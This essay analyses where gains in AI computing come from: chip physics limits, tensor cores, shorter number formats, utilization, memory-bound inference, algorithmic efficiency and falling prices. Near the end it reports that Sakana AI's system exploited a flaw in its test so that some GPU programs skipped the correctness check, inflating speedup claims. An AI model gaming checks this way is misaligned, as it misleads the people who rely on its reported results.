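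### How fast a single chip can become

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* analyzes 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Of the 21 features it considers as possible explanations for their speed, transistor size and the number of cores are enough to account for 95% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Doubling the number of cores made a GPU about 1.9 times as fast. Halving the transistor size with the same number of cores made it about 1.3 times as fast, but smaller transistors also leave room for more cores.

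The researchers then continued both trends until they met a limit. Transistors cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, not far above the diameter of a silicon atom, and most of the researchers' estimates for the practical limit were below 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one. This has a limit too, since no GPU in the data had fewer than 600,000 transistors per core, and those used for AI had at least 2.4 million. The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. The researchers predicted that the fastest GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

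That range is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers left out tensor cores, the circuits that Nvidia adds to its GPUs specifically to multiply small matrices, usually with shorter numbers. For AI training, this makes a very large difference:

| Nvidia GPU | Ordinary 32-bit FLOP/s | 16-bit FLOP/s on tensor cores |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Blackwell, in the GB200 | 8 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |

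These chips are still just below the predicted range in 32-bit speed, the forecast's measure, so the forecast could yet prove right. But training depends mainly on tensor-core speed, and by that measure the H100 had already reached the top of the range and Blackwell is well past it. Tensor-core speed rose 2.5-fold between the two generations, while 32-bit speed hardly changed. A ceiling for AI chips based on the forecast would have been about 30 times too low. Tensor cores are also made of transistors, so they face the same physical limits. If Blackwell's ratio of tensor-core to 32-bit speed held, tensor-core speed would level off at about 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, at most about 12 times that of a Blackwell GPU.

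Another assumption probably made the forecast too optimistic. Epoch AI assumed that transistors would keep shrinking as fast as they had from 2006 to 2021, and measured their size by the manufacturers' process names. TSMC's new processes now arrive more slowly and increase density less than one would expect from those names. However, Epoch AI did not account for stacking circuits in layers, which could raise the limit.

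### Limits on price and density

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive needed a limit on the price of computing rather than its speed. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected price improvements to level off after about six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, relative to 2020. This allowed for specialized chips and cheaper production as well as smaller transistors. At 1.4-fold a year, a millionfold improvement would take 41 years, so the limit would have no effect until about 2061. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, it would still take 35 years. Any forecast about the next decade therefore depends far more on the pace of improvement than on this limit.

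Epoch AI's GPU forecast appears to contain a conversion mistake that makes it seem to support Cotra's figure. Its researchers converted their speed limit into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over a three-year working life. The top of that range is a million times the 2020 level of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar implied by the $100 billion projection, which matches Cotra's improvement. But three years is about 10⁸ seconds, so a GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² operations in its whole life, which means the range is per GPU, not per dollar. If a GPU cost $10,000, the limit would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, only 10 to 100 times the 2020 level. Tensor cores would raise that limit, but most of Cotra's millionfold improvement would still have to come from somewhere else.

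Veedrac, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, was more optimistic about transistors. According to Epoch AI, Veedrac argued in 2021 that a 20- to 100-fold increase in density was probably achievable, depending on whether manufacturers could stack chips without losing too much to wiring and power. At the pace of TSMC's plans from N3 to A14, however, a 20-fold increase would take more than 50 years. The industry's roadmap has also delayed one target for the spacing of wires, a half-pitch of 8 nanometres, from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac's increase may still be physically possible, but gains at the Bottom are coming too slowly to be of much use to a lab planning its next few training runs.

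### If spending stops growing

A lab with a fixed budget and training runs of constant length could use more compute only as computing became cheaper. Repeating the 1,600-fold growth in training compute between GPT-3 and Grok 4 would take 22 years if price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, and more than a century at the 6% a year seen before mid-2024. If chips levelled off in the 2030s at 12 times their present speed and their price did not fall, the lab would never reach 1,600-fold growth.

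Under the assumptions of Gundlach and colleagues, once leading developers stop raising their budgets, the difference in loss between them and a developer with a small fixed budget shrinks by about 19% a year. If chips also stopped improving, it would still shrink by about 15% a year, because everyone would still benefit from better algorithms.

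## How much software, algorithms and chip design have added

### Where faster AI chips came from

Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, was the last of its leading AI chips without tensor cores. It performed about 10¹³ operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The B200, a Blackwell GPU announced in 2024, performs 9 × 10¹⁵ a second on 4-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. That is about 850 times as many in eight years. Nvidia's specifications for the two chips allow a rough split into four causes:

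| Source of the gain | P100 | B200 | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 25 million | 130 million | 5.2× | 24% |
| Chip area | 610 mm² | about 1,600 mm², in two dies | 2.6× | 14% |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor | 1,400 | 10,800 | 7.8× | 30% |
| Bits per number | 32 | 4 | 8× | 31% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms, as in the earlier split of training compute. Only the first row shows the effect of smaller transistors. If speed had risen only in proportion to density, chips would have become about 1.23 times as fast each year. The last two rows are hardware architecture, which belongs to the Top, and account for about 61% of the gain.

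Chip area fits neither category well, because larger dies and the packaging that joins them come from advances in manufacturing but do not make transistors smaller. A lithography machine can print only a little over 800 square millimetres at once, so Nvidia had to join two dies to make a larger chip. The added area raises the speed of each chip but improves price-performance much less, because each chip uses more silicon.

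Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributed even less to the Bottom in a 2023 talk on how inference had become 1,000 times as fast in about a decade. He credited number formats with a factor of 16, more complex instructions with 12.5, skipping zeros with 2, and better manufacturing processes with only 2.5.

Tensor cores get more arithmetic out of each transistor by doing many multiplications per instruction and reusing the numbers they fetch, whereas an ordinary core has to fetch an instruction and its numbers for every multiplication. The first tensor cores, introduced in 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices at a time, which takes 64 multiplications, and used each number four times. They roughly quadrupled the number of 16-bit operations per transistor. That number hardly changed in the next generation, doubled with the H100 in 2022, and then fell by about an eighth in the B200. Leiserson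 and his co-authors expected gains at the Top to be irregular in this way.

Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to shorter number formats as chips have begun to support them. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. Together, these could make a chip at most about four times as fast. A 4-bit number can take 16 different values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two, so accuracy will probably suffer before the 1-bit limit is reached. At the pace since 2016, one halving every 2.7 years, that limit would be reached by about 2030.

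Training has gained less from short number formats than the table suggests, because labs have used 4-bit numbers mainly to run trained models. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the B200 is about 106 times as fast as the P100.

### The limit on tuning training code

Since AI developers already use tuned matrix libraries, what they can still gain depends on utilization. If the algorithm and number format stay the same, a program cannot run faster than the chip's peak speed, so the largest possible speedup is

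1 / utilization

At 40% utilization, that is 2.5.

Published figures are close to this level. In 2022 Google reported 46% for training its PaLM language model and put GPT-3 at 21%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The leading labs have since disclosed little about their training runs, so these figures may be out of date, but with the algorithm and format fixed, no lab can have improved on Llama 3's figures by more than a factor of 2.6.

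Epoch AI found that utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would account for 7% of the growth in training compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 0% to 12%. At that rate, utilization would go from 40% to 100% in just under ten years, but in practice it would stop rising sooner because chips also have to wait for data and for one another. A new generation of chips can even lower utilization at first if its arithmetic speeds up more than its memory and engineers have not yet rewritten the code to suit it.

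Some training runs would also be impossible without performance engineering. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide it among thousands and keep them all busy. FlashAttention, another example of performance engineering, reorganizes one step of a language model so that the chip reads and writes its main memory less often. Like the 2020 article's matrix program, it works on small blocks of data. This saves time and electricity without reducing the number of FLOP.

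Larger gains were available where the starting code was poor. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites DAWNBench, a contest to train an image classifier cheaply. Within a year, entrants had cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Higher utilization contributed to this, as did better algorithms and lower cloud prices.

### Running finished models

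Arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast a chip can run a finished language model. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 50 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so with a single user each token takes at least

50 GB / 3.35 TB/s ≈ 15 milliseconds

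The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, would take only 0.05 milliseconds. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each user has a KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far, which the chip has to read separately. AI agents build up large caches over long tasks.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore introduced an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Using this index and data on chip sales, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Both figures count the same growing stock of chips, so agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit speed must have risen by

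4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.8

Most of that probably came from better memory and faster connections. The B200, for example, reads memory 2.4 times as fast as the H100. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but reads memory 43% faster, an improvement that FLOP/s doesn't measure.

Nvidia claims much larger gains for its next generation of chips. In *More Performance From Every Byte*, Elmeleegy (2026) wrote that agentic throughput per dollar rose by up to 30 times between Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin, while memory capacity per GPU rose by about 3%. He credited Nvidia's practice of designing processors, networks, storage and software together, which lets it move each cache to the cheapest memory that is fast enough. This is close to what Leiserson and his co-authors hoped a company that controls a whole big system component would do. But the 30-times figure is the manufacturer's best case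 on one benchmark, and the new chips also have a newer, faster type of memory.

### Measuring better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

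Conventional algorithms have improved at very different rates. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. The share that had improved faster than hardware rose with the size of the problem, from 18% of families at a thousand items of data to 43% at a billion. Some advances are only theoretical. For instance, Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 method for multiplying matrices and its successors have such large overheads that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation.

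Their survey covers problems with exact answers, so it leaves out neural network training. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured progress there by retraining image classifiers from different years until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The result depends on details of the training. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes through the data as after the full 90, and if its developers had stopped at 62, the gain would have been 30-fold.

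Hernandez and Brown also made an early estimate of effective compute. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the algorithmic gain by then was about 25-fold, so

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

Retraining every old language model design at today's scale would be far too expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published results. They treated any improvement that model size and data could not explain as algorithmic progress. They found that efficiency had doubled about every eight months, or grown 2.83-fold a year. Epoch AI, where several of them worked, now uses a rate of about threefold a year.

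Training compute grows 4.17-fold a year and better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.83 a year, so effective compute grows nearly 12-fold a year. Algorithms account for about 42% of this growth on a logarithmic scale. These figures are rough because the two rates cover different years.

### Gains that depend on scale

The estimate by Ho and his co-authors implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. Neil Thompson co-wrote both studies.

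Researchers took a small modern model, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the individual gains should have made the model 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but the measured gain was 7.9 times because they overlapped. Even after adding estimates from other research for better data and other improvements, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency for small models.

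The missing gains appeared when they increased the scale. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process a whole passage in parallel. As training compute C rises, the reducible part of the loss falls roughly as C^(−a) for an LSTM and C^(−b) for a Transformer, with b larger than a. An LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match a Transformer that uses C, and the Transformer's advantage grows as

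C^(b/a − 1)

In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to a typical large budget of 2023, it was 352-fold for an early Transformer. Another 3.7-fold came from the "Chinchilla" finding of 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The smaller improvements added 2.6-fold:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

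The team's more exact total is a factor of 3,360, and the two large changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The annual rate comes to a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.83, which would reduce algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute from 42% to about 34%.

Part of the measured progress comes from using an existing invention at a larger scale. If developers had invented nothing more and only kept training Transformers with more compute, the Transformers' efficiency would still have risen by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. For a small model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total efficiency gain since 2012 may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

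This weakens the forecast that cheap models will soon catch up, which depends on the assumption that a developer with $1,000 benefits from better algorithms as much as a leading lab does. It also means that the Top cannot fully replace the Bottom, because some of the algorithmic gains would stop if training compute stopped growing.

The evidence for this is inconclusive. Ho and his co-authors had looked for changes in how steeply loss falls with compute and found them negligible. That result came from published models, so Branwen's objection applies to it too. But FutureTech's experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure extends their trends to budgets about a million times larger than the smallest in the fit. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, a gap that better training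 data might explain. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cites an estimate that these models brought a gain equivalent to a further tenfold increase in training compute, though their answers are more expensive to produce.

### What falling prices show

Prices offer a different check because they reflect everything that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a smaller fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They priced whole benchmark runs instead of single tokens because reasoning models may cost less per token but use many more tokens.

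To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open models. Any company may download and host these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. This figure also includes gains from better-tuned inference software and from running models with lower-precision numbers, so it measures everything at the Top except chip design. Its closeness to the rate for training is partly a coincidence, because a method that makes training cheaper doesn't necessarily make the model cheaper to run.

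Users did not spend less as a result. The cost of running a benchmark on a typical new model stayed flat or rose, because developers moved to larger models and longer reasoning. Leiserson's comparison with petrol fits this well.

### Uneven inventions, steady trends

Leiserson and his co-authors were largely right that individual gains would be uneven and sporadic. Two changes produced most of the algorithmic progress that FutureTech could trace, and much of the gain from tensor cores came in one jump in 2017. Prices also fell unevenly. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the price of the highest level of performance fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

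The totals have been much steadier than this suggests. Hernandez and Brown remarked on the regularity of progress in image classification, and *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes inference software as improving every day between the yearly jumps in hardware. Many small gains in different places average out, and growing budgets keep raising the value of inventions that work best at scale. Keeping the trend steady also takes a great deal of effort, as it did with miniaturization at the Bottom. According to economists whom Hernandez and Brown cite, keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

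### AI as the performance engineer

The 2020 article treated engineers' time as a cost that could make a speed-up not worth pursuing. AI systems now do some of this work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It made one matrix routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Those two figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time:

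0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.01

AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. DeepMind said that tuning such a routine now took days instead of weeks. AlphaEvolve's improved method for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. These savings are valuable at Google's scale but small compared with the yearly gains from new chips and algorithms.

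Automatic testing works only if the test is sound. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its AI system had written GPU programs that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code. The company soon acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the test that let some programs skip the check for correct answers.

AI labour is not yet especially cheap either. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The company pays less than list price for its own models, but the chips that run them could otherwise train or serve other models.

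Even free labour would remove only part of the constraint. A lab could try thousands of optimizations without knowing in advance which would help, and could retune its code every time a researcher changed the model, but it could not push utilization above 100%. It would also still need experiments to find better algorithms, because a method that works best at scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

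*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T grows too. But AI researchers had more compute every year, which may be why they found methods that favour large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for and find methods that do not need more.
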